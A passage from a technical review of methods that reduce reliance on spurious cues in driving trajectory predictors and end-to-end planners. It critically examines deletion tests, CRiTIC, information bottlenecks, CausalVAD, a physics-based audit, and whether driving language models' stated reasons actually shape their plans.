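| Worst-case change to another agent's track | Forecasts that swing with a neighbour's small movements | That the neighbour has influence, but not whether it should |
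| Road bent into a turn | Extending past motion instead of following the map | Little, as long as the traffic bends with the road |
| New dataset or city | Patterns that hold only where the training data came from | Whether a cue is local, if combined with deletion |
| Risky scenes set aside for testing | Failures in rare, dangerous interactions | How well the model handles relevant road users |
| Closed-loop driving | Slow forecasts, and errors that arise from the car's own actions | Whether neighbours help, if the same predictor runs with and without them |
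| Planning-aware score | Errors that would change the car's plan | Whether spurious cues reach the plan, if combined with deletion |

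## Training predictors to ignore irrelevant road users

Most methods for reducing reliance on irrelevant road users are applied during training. Some change the recordings so that irrelevant cars become less predictive of the target's motion. Others change the network or its loss so that less information about other agents reaches the forecast. Both approaches can lower a model's sensitivity in the deletion test, but a model also does better on that test if it gives less weight to all other road users, including relevant ones.

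### Deleting agents during training

A model that trains on many scenes with some of their parked cars missing should learn to predict without relying on them. Roelofs and colleagues tried this with the version of MultiPath++ that predicts all agents. During training, they deleted surrounding agents, each with a probability of 10%, which worked better than 50% or 80%. One variant could delete any agent whose future the Waymo benchmark does not require models to predict. The other deleted only the stationary agents in that group, which are less likely to influence other road users. Neither variant needs human labels.

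The table shows how prediction errors changed when all non-causal agents were then deleted from the validation scenes. Errors are in metres, and Abs(Δ) is the average absolute change in error per scene.

| Deletions during training | minADE before test deletion | minADE after | Abs(Δ) | Abs(Δ) ÷ minADE before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| Any surrounding agent | 0.948 | 0.988 | 0.209 | 22.0% |
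| Stationary agents only | 0.819 | 0.837 | 0.183 | 22.3% |

Deleting stationary agents during training cut Abs(Δ) by 19% and made the model 9% more accurate on unaltered scenes. Removing irrelevant agents from a scene then raised its average error by only 1.8 centimetres, compared with 4.5 centimetres before. Deleting agents of any kind during training lowered the relative sensitivity just as much but raised the error on unaltered scenes by 5%. Some of those deletions probably removed cars that mattered, so the model had to predict a driver's braking without data on the car that caused it.

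Human labels helped less than this simple rule. Roelofs and colleagues added altered copies of about 30,000 labelled validation scenes to the training data. They then trained a MultiPath++ model to predict only the self-driving car, while randomly deleting non-causal agents. On the remaining validation scenes, relative sensitivity fell from 38.0% to 37.0%, Abs(Δ) from 0.150 to 0.138 metres and minADE from 0.395 to 0.373 metres. The effect may have been small because the original training scenes had no labels to guide the deletions. The baseline may also have trained on the altered copies, since the paper describes it as using the new training set. In that case, the comparison measures only the effect of the additional random deletions.

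The invented example of the parked cars shows a limit of this method. If training deletes the cars from a random half of the 1,000 approaches, cars remain in 135 approaches that end in a right turn and 35 that do not, so the model still gives a right turn a probability of 79% when cars are present. Of the 830 approaches without cars, 165 end in a right turn, so the probability when cars are absent rises from 4.5% to 20%. After a parking ban, the model's average loss would be 0.64, compared with 0.96 for the original model and 0.61 for one that ignores the cars.

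Deleting agents from training scenes solves most of the problem with the parking ban. But if residents start parking there all day, the model still predicts a right turn with a probability of 79%. Deletion makes the absence of parked cars less informative, but it doesn't change how their presence affects the prediction. To fix that, training would also have to add parked cars to scenes that had none. The deletion benchmark can't detect this fault because it never adds agents.

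At the 10% deletion rate that Roelofs and colleagues used, even the first effect should be weak. If deletions are independent, a row of five parked cars disappears completely only once in 100,000 samples. The researchers suggest that augmentation may help by exposing the model to emptier scenes, but deleting a tenth of the parked cars empties a scene far less than the test does, which deletes 87% of all agents. Reduced overfitting more likely explains most of the gain.

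### Larger training sets

More recordings also made MultiPath++ less sensitive. Roelofs and colleagues trained the all-agent version on random subsets of the Waymo data and averaged the results over three subsets of each size:

| Share of training data | minADE | Abs(Δ) | Abs(Δ) ÷ minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.222 | 0.448 | 37.0% |
| 20% | 1.039 | 0.386 | 37.2% |
| 50% | 0.947 | 0.266 | 28.0% |
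| 80% | 0.901 | 0.236 | 26.2% |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.226 | 25.1% |

Training on ten times as much data halved Abs(Δ). Relative sensitivity did not improve between 10% and 20% of the data, then fell sharply up to 50% and slowly after that. Going from half the data to all of it lowered it by 2.9 percentage points. If every further doubling lowered it by the same amount, halving the remaining sensitivity would take about twenty times as much data as Waymo released.

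This result fits the earlier point that more recordings from the same streets reduce coincidental patterns but not those with a shared cause. The experiment does not show how much of the remaining 25% comes from shared causes, because unfamiliar empty scenes also contribute to it.

### Simulated scenes with known causes

A recording cannot show what a driver would have done without a particular neighbour, but a simulator can. Rahimi and colleagues used the simulated pedestrian scenes described earlier to teach a network how much each neighbour matters. For each scene, they removed one agent i at a time and measured its effect on the target's path, $\mathcal E_i$. The network's encoder converted the full scene and the reduced scene into vectors $p_\varnothing$ and $p_i$. The distance between them is

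$$d_i=1-\frac{p_\varnothing^\top p_i}{\lVert p_\varnothing\rVert\,\lVert p_i\rVert}$$

Removing an agent that matters should change the encoded scene more than removing one that does not, so training aims for

$$\mathcal E_i<\mathcal E_j\ \Rightarrow\ d_i<d_j$$

One version of the method needs only a yes-or-no label for each agent. With $d^+$ for the distance after removing a causal agent, its loss is

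$$L_{\text{contrast}}=-\log\frac{\exp(d^+/\tau)}{\exp(d^+/\tau)+\sum_{k\ \text{non-causal}}\exp(d_k/\tau)}$$

where τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to small differences. The loss falls as $d^+$ grows and the other distances shrink. It treats all causal agents alike, including one that shifts the target's path by 20 centimetres and one that shifts it by 2 metres. The second version uses the measured effects to train for the correct order. Both versions made the network respond more accurately to removals in simulation. The ordered version mattered most in unfamiliar scenes, such as denser crowds or a narrow street instead of an open area.

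The researchers then trained one network on two tasks at once, learning causal effects from the simulated scenes and forecasting from real recordings of pedestrians. The network was more accurate than the baseline, AutoBot, when trained on a quarter of the real recordings, and more accurate than every other model in the comparison when trained on half.

The gain is useful where real data are scarce, but it does not prove that the network learned which real neighbours matter, because the pedestrian recordings have no causal labels. For driving, the simulator would also need traffic signals, shops and other causes that affect several cars' paths at once. Without them, the simulator's irrelevant cars might carry no information about the target's path, and a network could learn to ignore them in simulation but still rely on them in real traffic.

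### Penalties for patterns that vary between places

Spurious patterns often differ between places, so recordings from several places can help to identify them. In ordinary training, researchers usually merge the recordings and lose this information. Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting*, kept the places separate and added a penalty to the loss. Let φ be the encoder, g the decoder, and $R^e$ the average loss in place e. The objective is

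$$\min_{\phi,g}\ \frac1{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\Bigl[R^e(\phi,g)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_g R^e(\phi,g)\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

The gradient $\nabla_g R^e$ measures how the loss in one place would respond to a small change in the decoder. If it is zero in every place, no such change would improve the forecasts in any of them. λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the predictor in the parked-car example also trains on a second street with as many approaches, right turns and parked cars, but no shops. There, 30% of drivers turn right whether or not cars are parked. A model trained on both streets predicts a right turn with 55% probability when cars are parked and 17% when they are not. Its average loss is 0.54, compared with 0.61 for always predicting 30%, so ordinary training still leads the model to rely on parked cars.

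But 55% is too low for the first street and too high for the second. The two streets' gradients cancel when averaged, so ordinary training stops there. The penalty squares each street's gradient before adding them, so they no longer cancel. If the encoder discards the parked cars and the model always predicts 30%, changing the decoder cannot improve the forecast on either street, so the penalty is zero. With a large enough λ, this model has the lowest total loss. If the second street had the same shops and parking habits as the first, the penalty would not help.

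Liu and colleagues tested the method on pedestrian recordings from five places. They added an artificial input that represented measurement noise but partly revealed the future path, because it grew with the change in a person's velocity over the next eight time steps. Its scale was 1, 2, 4 or 8 in the four training places and up to 64 in the fifth. At 64, the ordinarily trained model had an average error of 3.0, about three times its error at the training scales. The model trained with the penalty was much less sensitive to the scale, and increasing λ helped further.

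On the original recordings, without the artificial cue, the average error at an unseen place fell 15%, from 0.536 to 0.457. The 0.457 figure varied by 0.054 between training runs. This is encouraging, but the experiments used two pedestrian datasets, one of them only to test adaptation, and no vehicle data, so they are a narrow basis for claims about driving.

The penalty also discards useful local habits. In simulated crowds that differed only in how far apart people kept, it brought no improvement. At an unfamiliar distance of 0.6 metres, the error was 0.191 with the penalty and 0.192 without it. Adding a second encoder for local style reduced the error to 0.112. A self-driving car has the same problem in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The side of the road that traffic uses varies between cities, but predictions there must account for it.

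### Swapping the features that seem spurious

Recordings do not always come with useful divisions into places. Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli (2024), in *CaDeT*, instead create variation inside the network. (Their method is unrelated to the similarly named CADET of Guo and colleagues, mentioned earlier.) The network represents agents and lanes as a graph that changes over time, and computes two sets of attention weights from the same queries and keys:

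$$\alpha_C=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \alpha_S=\text{softmax}\!\left(-\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The first set selects features that the method treats as causal, and the second selects those it treats as spurious. Because of the minus sign, a neighbour with a high weight in one set has a low weight in the other.

The next step changes only the spurious features. As Pourkeshavarz and colleagues describe, the method calculates their mean and standard deviation over a small batch of scenes and estimates how uncertain those statistics are. It then draws random replacements from the plausible range, which keeps the altered features fairly realistic. If ℓ is the ordinary prediction loss and $\ell_I$ the loss after inserting replacement I, the objective in outline is

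$$\min\ \ell+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_I(\ell_I)$$

Losses of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 from three replacements have a variance of 0.027, while three losses of 0.5 have a variance of zero. The second term therefore pushes the network to make forecasts that do not depend on the swapped features.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report state-of-the-art accuracy on two large driving datasets and better robustness to several kinds of change in the scene. The method's weakness is how it separates causal features from spurious ones. It uses attention weights, which reflect what lowers the loss. Parked cars that strongly predict a right turn can therefore get a high causal weight and a low spurious one, and then swapping hardly affects them. The objective has no term that would move them to the spurious set. The method can reduce reliance on features that are already fairly unhelpful for prediction, but the network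 may still rely on a spurious cue that is consistently useful.

### A learned graph that gates attention

Ahmadi and colleagues try to identify relevant agents directly. Their model, CRiTIC, contains the learned filter discussed earlier, and works as follows:

1. An encoder summarises each agent's track together with the nearby map, without mixing in the other agents.
2. A separate network compares every pair of agents and gives each possible link a value between 0 (no influence) and 1 (influence).
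3. The links control how much information passes between agents in the attention layers of a modified MTR, which makes the forecast.

Without further constraints, the network could simply set every link to 1. The researchers therefore penalise the difference between the average link probability q and a small target p:

$$L_{\text{sparse}}=q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The model can use only a limited number of links between agents. A second training task hides parts of the agents' encoded tracks and has the network reconstruct them from the linked agents, which favors links that carry useful information.

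With Φ for the ordinary attention weights, A for the matrix of link values, V′ for the normalised value vectors and N for random noise, the gated attention is

$$(\Phi\odot A)\,V'+\alpha\,\bigl(\Phi\odot(1-A)\bigr)\,N$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Suppose a car has an attention weight of 0.3 and a link value of 0.1. Its information enters with a weight of only 0.03, and noise enters with a weight of 0.27α. The noise makes it costly during training to attend to an agent without a strong link. When the model is in use, α is zero, and a threshold decides which links remain.

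This design does not solve the problem of shared causes. The method builds on Granger causality, under which X causes Y if X's past helps predict Y's future beyond what Y's own past provides. A car that moves off at the same green light half a second before the target meets this definition, even if the target's driver never notices it. Granger causality measures much the same thing as the mutual information that led to spurious cues. Ahmadi and colleagues leave confounders to future work.

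The model is nonetheless much less sensitive to deletions. The table gives results for models trained to predict only the self-driving car, with errors in metres:

| Model | minADE before deletion | minADE after | Abs(Δ) ÷ minADE before |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.339 | 0.360 | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC, 20% of links kept | 0.362 | 0.380 | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, 4% of links kept | 0.389 | 0.399 | 9.9% |

The paper's main claim, a 54% improvement in robustness without significant loss of accuracy, comes from comparing the first and last rows. But in those rows, the error on unaltered scenes is 15% higher for CRiTIC. Even with the irrelevant agents removed, MTR is more accurate on average than both versions of CRiTIC. CRiTIC's forecasts change less when those agents are removed, which may be valuable if it prevents occasional large failures, but the averages do not show whether it does.

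Keeping only 4% of the links also seems too strict. Human labellers marked 13% of agents as causal, so if the 4% applies to the self-driving car's own links, the model can use at most about a third of the agents they marked. The labellers deliberately included doubtful cases, but probably not enough to triple the count.

A fairer comparison uses the same architecture with and without the network that finds the links, in models that also predict other agents. Adding the network lowered relative sensitivity from 23.6% to 15.4% and raised minADE by the one centimetre reported earlier. Almost all of the reduction came from the basic link network, and the reconstruction task contributed only 0.3 percentage points. But the unmodified MTR had a sensitivity of 19.5% in the same setting. Ahmadi and colleagues had removed the map from MTR's encoder to isolate relations between agents, which may have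 made the model depend more on traffic. If so, part of the reduction only offsets the effect of removing the map.

On Waymo's ordinary benchmark, which covers other road users, CRiTIC and MTR had nearly equal test errors of 0.603 and 0.605 metres. The loss of accuracy may therefore occur only when predicting the self-driving car's path, or it may depend on how many links the model keeps.

Ahmadi and colleagues also report that CRiTIC performs up to 29% better across domains, based on recordings from the INTERACTION dataset. This figure is the reduction, relative to MTR, in the gap between errors in familiar and unfamiliar driving scenarios. MTR's average error rose from 0.14 metres in familiar scenarios to 0.42 in unfamiliar ones, a gap of 0.28. CRiTIC's rose from 0.19 to 0.39, a gap of 0.20. CRiTIC's gap is smaller mostly because its error in familiar scenarios is larger. In unfamiliar scenarios,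 its average error was only 7% lower than MTR's, and its endpoint error was the same.

### A limit on information about other agents

Jost and colleagues use a conditional information bottleneck, a module that compresses what the model knows about surrounding agents before it combines this with the map and the target. It needs no labels and fits into existing predictors. Let U be the encoded surrounding agents, H the encoded target, Z the compressed version of U, and Y the target's future path. Training minimises

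$$L=-I(Z;Y\mid H)+\beta\,I(Z;U\mid H)$$

The first term rewards information that helps predict the path beyond what can be predicted from the target's own motion. The second penalizes all the information about surrounding agents that passes through, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The parked-car example shows what this objective selects. Whether cars are parked on the cross street carries 0.64 units of information, and knowing it reduces the uncertainty about a right turn by 0.32 units. Passing the whole cue through the bottleneck is worthwhile if

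$$0.32>0.64\,\beta$$

that is, if β is below about 0.5. The objective compares an agent's usefulness in the training data with its cost and does not ask whether it influences the driver. A pedestrian who matters greatly but only in rare scenes may lower the average loss less than the parked cars, and so lose out first as the price rises.

The effect on accuracy depended on the predictor. The researchers tuned β for each model, trained the nuScenes and marginal Waymo models with five random seeds and BeTop with three, and obtained these average errors in metres:

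| Model | minADE without bottleneck | minADE with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| QEANet (nuScenes, ten paths) | 1.053 ± 0.010 | 1.042 ± 0.016 |
| LAformer (nuScenes, ten paths) | 0.948 ± 0.012 | 0.985 ± 0.006 |
| MTR (Waymo) | 0.673 ± 0.003 | 0.664 ± 0.003 |
| EDA (Waymo) | 0.654 ± 0.004 | 0.640 ± 0.006 |
| BeTop (Waymo, joint) | 0.988 ± 0.002 | 1.018 ± 0.023 |

MTR and EDA improved by 1 to 2%, slightly more than the variation between seeds. QEANet's gain was within that variation. BeTop became 3% less accurate and LAformer 4%, although LAformer's NLL improved from 36.9 to 35.7. Jost and colleagues suggest that LAformer benefits little because it is designed mainly to filter lanes and makes less use of other agents.

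With the bottleneck, LAformer's NLL was 35.7 when the model received all surrounding agents and 34.0 when it received none. The surrounding agents therefore made the predicted probabilities worse overall, even though the bottleneck was supposed to admit only helpful information. Without the bottleneck, they improved the NLL from 38.5 to 36.9.

Some of the accuracy gains owe little to better use of surrounding agents. QEANet improved by about a centimetre with surrounding agents and by slightly less without them, and Jost and colleagues conclude that it did not learn to use them better. They claim that MTR and EDA did learn to use them more selectively, partly because the benefit of including them increased. However, their figures for the scenes used in the Shapley analysis show that the benefit decreased for MTR. Surrounding agents lowered its error by 0.193 metres without the bottleneck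 and by 0.172 metres with it. For EDA the benefit was practically unchanged, at 0.168 and 0.171 metres.

The bottleneck did make all four of the models that Jost and colleagues tested for robustness less sensitive. Noise on the input tracks affected LAformer about a third as much as before, though the original effect was only 1 to 2%. In the deletion test, relative sensitivity changed as follows:

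| Model | Non-causal agents deleted | Causal agents deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 12.7% ± 1.7 | 61.7% ± 6.3 |
| MTR with bottleneck | 11.6% ± 0.3 | 58.1% ± 1.0 |
| EDA | 17.0% ± 0.4 | 72.7% ± 1.5 |
| EDA with bottleneck | 14.8% ± 0.7 | 65.6% ± 4.7 |

Only EDA's improvement for non-causal agents is clearly larger than the variation between seeds. A good predictor should change its forecast when a relevant car disappears, so the lower figures in the last column are not necessarily an improvement, although Jost and colleagues also treat them as one. A weaker response may mean that the model handles missing information better, or that it gives too little weight to the car in front.

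The agents that helped still varied between separately trained versions of MTR, and causal agents were no more likely to be helpful than before. But causal agents that helped all five versions now reduced the NLL by about 3 on average, up from about 0.5. The average harm from non-causal agents that worsened all five versions' predictions fell from above 4 to below 3.5. The bottleneck may therefore have made some relevant agents more useful without making the model better at finding them. Jost and colleagues conclude that it does not give models a way to distinguish causal from non-causal agents.

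### Finding causes or using all neighbours less

The table compares the methods. The sensitivity figures come from different models and training sets, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Method | Extra information needed | Effect on ordinary error | Sensitivity to non-causal deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting stationary agents | None | 9% lower | 25.1% → 22.3% |
| Deleting labelled non-causal agents | Human labels | 6% lower | 38.0% → 37.0% |
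| Training on all Waymo data instead of a tenth | More recordings | 26% lower | 37.0% → 25.1% |
| Learning effects in simulation | Simulated scenes with agents removed | Lower for pedestrians | Not tested on traffic |
| Penalising differences between places | The place of each recording | 15% lower at one pedestrian site | Not tested on traffic |
| CaDeT | None | State of the art, according to its paper | Robustness gains, according to its paper |
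| CRiTIC, 20% of links, against MTR | None | 7% higher | 21.5% → 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, 4% of links, against MTR | None | 15% higher | 21.5% → 9.9% |
| Information bottleneck, MTR | None | 1% lower | 12.7% → 11.6% |
| Information bottleneck, EDA | None | 2% lower | 17.0% → 14.8% |

Deleting stationary agents offers the best balance of effort and benefit, since it needs no labels and improves accuracy. But there is the least reason to think it identifies which agents affect the target's motion, because a stationary car may be blocking the target's lane. CRiTIC reduces sensitivity the most, but mainly by keeping very few links between agents.

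To tell whether a method finds causes, the deletion test has to cover both kinds of agent. If a method merely reduces the influence of every neighbour by a tenth, both sensitivities should fall by roughly a tenth. Their ratio would then stay the same:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\text{Abs}(\Delta)\text{ for causal agents}}{\text{Abs}(\Delta)\text{ for non-causal agents}}$$

With the information bottleneck, this ratio rises from 4.9 to 5.0 for MTR and from 4.3 to 4.4 for EDA. These changes are far smaller than the variation between seeds. A general reduction in the use of neighbours would therefore produce nearly all of the bottleneck's effect in this test.

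For CRiTIC, Ahmadi and colleagues report results only for deleting non-causal agents, so the ratio is unknown. There is some evidence that CRiTIC's links are not arbitrary, because they match human labels with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.37. A random ranking would score about 0.13, the share of agents that are causal. But causal agents tend to be close to the self-driving car, so a rule that keeps the nearest agents would also beat a random ranking and might do as well as the learned graph.

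Two controls would help show what CRiTIC's graph contributes. Researchers could replace its links with the same number of links to the nearest agents, retrain the model, and compare its accuracy and response to causal deletions with the original's. They could also reduce the weight of all surrounding agents equally in the original MTR until it was as sensitive to non-causal deletions as CRiTIC. If CRiTIC responded more strongly to causal deletions and had lower error than this adjusted MTR, its graph would contribute more than a general reduction in the weight of surrounding agents.

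Tests that add agents would detect the fault that deletion tests miss. For example, researchers could place a row of parked cars from another recording along an empty kerb, well clear of the target's path and sight lines. A model that has learned only to handle missing cars might still start predicting right turns once they are added.

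## Spurious cues in end-to-end driving models

An end-to-end model is a single network that developers train to turn sensor data into a driving plan. Two widely studied examples, UniAD and VAD, still have stages for perception, prediction and planning, but the stages pass vectors to one another and train together. In outline, VAD's training loss adds up the errors of every stage:

$$L=L_{\text{detection}}+L_{\text{map}}+L_{\text{motion}}+L_{\text{plan}}$$

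Unlike training a predictor separately, end-to-end training also uses the planning error to update the prediction stage, so it puts extra weight on forecasts that affect the plan. If a wrong forecast for an oncoming car leads to a bad left turn, training on the planning loss adjusts the network to reduce that forecast error.

Prediction errors also become harder to detect, because the planning stage can learn to compensate for poor forecasts or ignore them and still produce a good plan. It can also learn shortcuts that bypass prediction altogether, the most powerful of which is to rely on the car's own speed.

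### Planning without looking at the road

The usual test for these models compares the planned path with the recorded one on nuScenes, up to three seconds ahead, and counts how many plans would hit another road user. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) built Ego-MLP, a small network that receives no camera images, only the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and driving command. They also measured how often a plan crosses the edge of the road.

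| Model | Average error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue straight at present speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, own motion given to the planner | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD, no own motion | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| VAD, own motion given to the planner | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, no own motion | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

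Ego-MLP does about as well as the best versions of UniAD and VAD on the two standard scores. When Li and colleagues fed VAD blank images, its perception stage failed completely, but its plans got only slightly worse. Setting its speed input to 100 metres per second, however, produced wildly impractical plans. The car drives straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, and in those scenes its current motion is usually enough to predict the next three seconds.

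Ego-MLP's plans leave the road almost twice as often as UniAD's, so the road-edge measure captures some of what Ego-MLP misses. But UniAD's plans also leave the road more often when speed is removed from its inputs. A planner needs to know the car's speed, and the problem is mainly that it can do well on the test with little other information.

Newer papers add results from NAVSIM, which simulates the plan among traffic that does not react, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator. Models that look similar on nuScenes score differently on Bench2Drive, where UniAD and VAD succeed in only 16 to 17% of tests and the newer DriveMoE succeeds in 49%. However, simulation alone does not rule out the shortcut, because a model without cameras matched one with cameras on nuPlan even when its plans steered the car among traffic that did not react (described below).

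### Subtracting the context from the scene

*CausalVAD*, the March 2026 paper by Tang and colleagues mentioned earlier, tries to remove spurious cues inside VAD. It starts from a causal graph of the model's own stages. Let B be the overhead view that VAD builds from its cameras, O the detected objects, M the map, A the moving agents and E the plan:

$$B\rightarrow O,\quad B\rightarrow M,\quad O\rightarrow A,\quad M\rightarrow A,\quad A\rightarrow E,\quad M\rightarrow E$$

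The agents and the map both affect the plan. They are correlated because both come from B and because the map shapes the agents' motion. Suppose the cars in the training data brake mostly at intersections. The planner may learn to slow down at intersections instead of reacting to the braking cars. It would then slow down at empty intersections and respond late when a car brakes elsewhere.

To counter this, the researchers run a trained VAD over all the training scenes and sort its vectors into typical contexts: ten for objects, three for map elements and six for agents. They freeze this dictionary and train a new network from scratch. For each vector s, attention over the dictionary estimates the part c that comes from context, and a learned gate g, between 0 and 1, decides how much of it to subtract:

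$$s'=s-g\odot c$$

In one nuScenes scene, a bus cuts in from the next lane. The bus's vector strongly resembles the context of a straight lane, where vehicles nearly always keep going straight. Subtracting the part of the vector that matches this context makes the bus's sideways movement easier to detect, and the planner's attention shifts to the bus.

The table compares CausalVAD with VAD-tiny, the small version of VAD on which it builds.

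| Measure | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Average planning error | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Collisions | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| Planning error on turns | 1.07 m | 0.69 m |
| Collisions on turns | 0.29% | 0.19% |
| Planning error with speed input set to zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| minADE for other road users | 0.87 m | 0.72 m |
| NAVSIM score | 80.5 | 87.2 |
| Bench2Drive success | 14.2% | 19.4% |

The NAVSIM result is probably the most convincing, because Tang and colleagues trained the model only on nuScenes. The planning error of 0.54 metres is weaker evidence, since Ego-MLP reached 0.35 metres without cameras. Tang and colleagues call 0.54 the lowest error of all the methods compared, but their table lists ORION, which includes a language model, at 0.34.

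The evidence on shortcuts is mixed. VAD-tiny's error is 43% higher on turns than on straight roads, and CausalVAD's is only 25% higher, so it seems less inclined to go straight by default. But it still depends heavily on speed. Setting the speed input to zero multiplies VAD-tiny's error by 9.4 and CausalVAD's by 8.9. (The paper also describes VAD-tiny as having no own-motion input, which is hard to square with this test unless the speed enters at an earlier stage.)

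The method has the same weakness as CaDeT. Its training loss is identical to VAD's, so if associating intersections with slowing down lowers the loss, training may close the gate and keep that cue. The dictionary also mixes valid patterns with spurious ones, because it summarises everything VAD learned about each context. Tang and colleagues call the method an approximation of backdoor adjustment, not a proof that the remaining effects are causal. A more direct test would measure how often the two models slow down at empty intersections with a green light, and how soon they brake for a car on an open road.

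### An audit based on physics

*CADET*, the June 2026 paper by Guo and colleagues, leaves the planner unchanged and looks for agents that influence the plan although they could not physically affect the car. The audit removes each agent's vector in turn, runs the planning stage again and records how far the plan moves. It divides this by the largest change in the scene to get an influence I between 0 and 1. It then scores the agent's physical relevance:

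$$\rho=c\cdot\max(\pi,\tau)\cdot\omega$$

Here c is the detector's confidence, π is how far the agent's present or projected position overlaps the car's corridor, and ω is a weight for the type of road user. The urgency τ rises as the time to a collision shrinks, and is zero for agents that are standing still, off the path or moving away. Leaving out a term for differences between environments, the final score is

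$$\text{reliance}=I\,(1-\rho)$$

The audit flags agents that score above 0.5, unless their ρ is 0.6 or more. A parked car beside the road with ρ = 0 and an influence of 0.8 scores 0.8, so the audit flags it. The car directly ahead has ρ = 0.9, so the audit exempts it no matter how much the planner relies on it.

Guo and colleagues first tested the audit on 400 synthetic scenes with a simple planner they had programmed to brake for roadside mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. Of the objects the audit flagged, 95% were spurious, compared with 34% when it used influence alone. The test favours the method, though, because nearly all the spurious objects stood off the path, which is what ρ measures.

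One audit tested SparseDrive, a published end-to-end model, on 81 nuScenes frames. Removing a physically relevant agent changed the plan by an average of 4.6% of its size, while removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%. The ratio of 9.5 suggests that SparseDrive mostly relies on the right agents. However, removing the most influential irrelevant agent in each frame changed the plan by an average of 4.8%, about as much as removing a typical relevant one.

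That comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it sets the largest of about 40 values per frame against an average. The ratio of 9.5 understates the problem, because the frames contained so many irrelevant agents and only 64 clearly relevant ones in total. The paper's stability index implies that removing all the irrelevant agents at once changed the plan by about 0.11. If the two scales are comparable, that is more than twice the effect of removing one relevant agent. The deletion tests on trajectory predictors showed the same pattern of many small dependencies.

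When the researchers removed the flagged agents from SparseDrive's input, its average error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and its collision rate from 0.00% to 0.08%. They conclude that displacement error cannot reveal a change in what a planner relies on. That is plausible given the results of Li and colleagues, but the increases could also mean that some of the flagged agents were useful evidence.

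### What geometry can decide

A physical test does not depend on how often parked cars and right turns occurred together. It works best in the clearest cases, such as a parked car on a side street that the self-driving car will never enter.

The audit works less well for road users who matter for reasons other than a possible collision. A school bus with its stop arm out on the other side of the road is stationary and outside the car's corridor, so ρ is about zero. If the planner stops for the bus, the audit may flag it as a spurious cue. The same applies to a police officer directing traffic from the kerb and a car in the next lane whose braking reveals a hazard the cameras cannot see.

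Road users who may soon affect the car cause a similar problem. *CausalDriveBench* separates "dormant" road users, such as a pedestrian waiting beside a crosswalk, from distractors that could not plausibly affect the car. A single movement could make a dormant road user relevant within half a second. Because ρ projects an agent's present velocity, it treats the waiting pedestrian much like a fixed object. Guo and colleagues report a related error in which the audit sometimes flags a slow, distant car that is beginning to cut in.

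Including the detector's confidence in ρ also risks flagging real obstacles. Suppose the detector gives a half-hidden stopped car directly ahead a confidence of 0.3. With ω = 1, its ρ is 0.3. If it is the most influential agent in the scene, it scores 0.7 and the audit flags it. That does little harm in an offline check, but the paper also proposes removing flagged agents during driving.

The flags also do not measure how serious the reliance is. The audit divides each agent's influence by the largest in the scene, so some agent always has an influence of 1. On a road with only irrelevant agents, it will flag at least one, even if that agent moves the plan by only a centimetre. Like any test that removes one agent at a time, the audit can also miss reliance spread over a group, such as a row of parked cars. Guo and colleagues plan a test for whole groups.

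Geometry is therefore more useful for flagging agents as possible spurious cues than for confirming that they are. A person could review the flagged agents, using the kind of question that Roelofs and colleagues asked their labellers.

### Driving models that state reasons

Some recent driving models write a short explanation before they produce a path, which seems to make it easier to find out what a plan depends on. These vision-language-action models combine a language model that accepts images with a component that outputs motion. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that receives camera images and the car's past motion, writes a "chain of causation" linking a decision to its causes, and then generates a path covering about the next six seconds.

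NVIDIA designed the training explanations to avoid several faults in older datasets, such as vague advice to be cautious and reasons that refer to events later in the video. Annotators mark the moment of decision, list only the evidence visible before it, and choose the decision from a fixed set, such as yielding or changing lanes. This keeps later events out of the explanation, but the reason the annotator picks may not be the driver's real one, which the recording does not contain.

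The paper reports up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases than a version that only outputs a path, and 25% fewer close encounters in closed-loop simulation. Further training with rewards made the model's stated reasons 37% more consistent with its actions. But consistency does not show that the reason produced the action. A model could write "slow down for the pedestrian" but plan to slow down only because the car was already braking.

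According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part of Alpamayo that generates the path has access to everything the language model has processed, including the images and the car's past motion. It can therefore produce a path without using the model's written reason for that path.

### Whether the reasons affect the plan

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the same language model on about 50,000 nuPlan samples and withheld different information from each. The scores below are for plans three seconds ahead, and higher is better. In the closed-loop test, other traffic did not react.

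| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, images, own motion and route | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| No reasons | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| No reasons and no images | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Reasons and images, but no own motion or route | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| Full version, stated decision replaced by a contradictory one | 92.4 | 92.2 |

Neither the reasons nor the images made any noticeable difference. In another test, the researchers flipped the car's past path left to right. The model still wrote a correct reason for turning left, for example, but planned a right turn. Every sample they inspected had such a contradiction.

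The steep drop without data on the car's own motion is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it may seem, because the model appears to receive images from a single moment. Those images cannot show how fast the car is moving, so any planner would struggle. The third row is more worrying, because a planner that cannot see the road should not perform as well as one that can.

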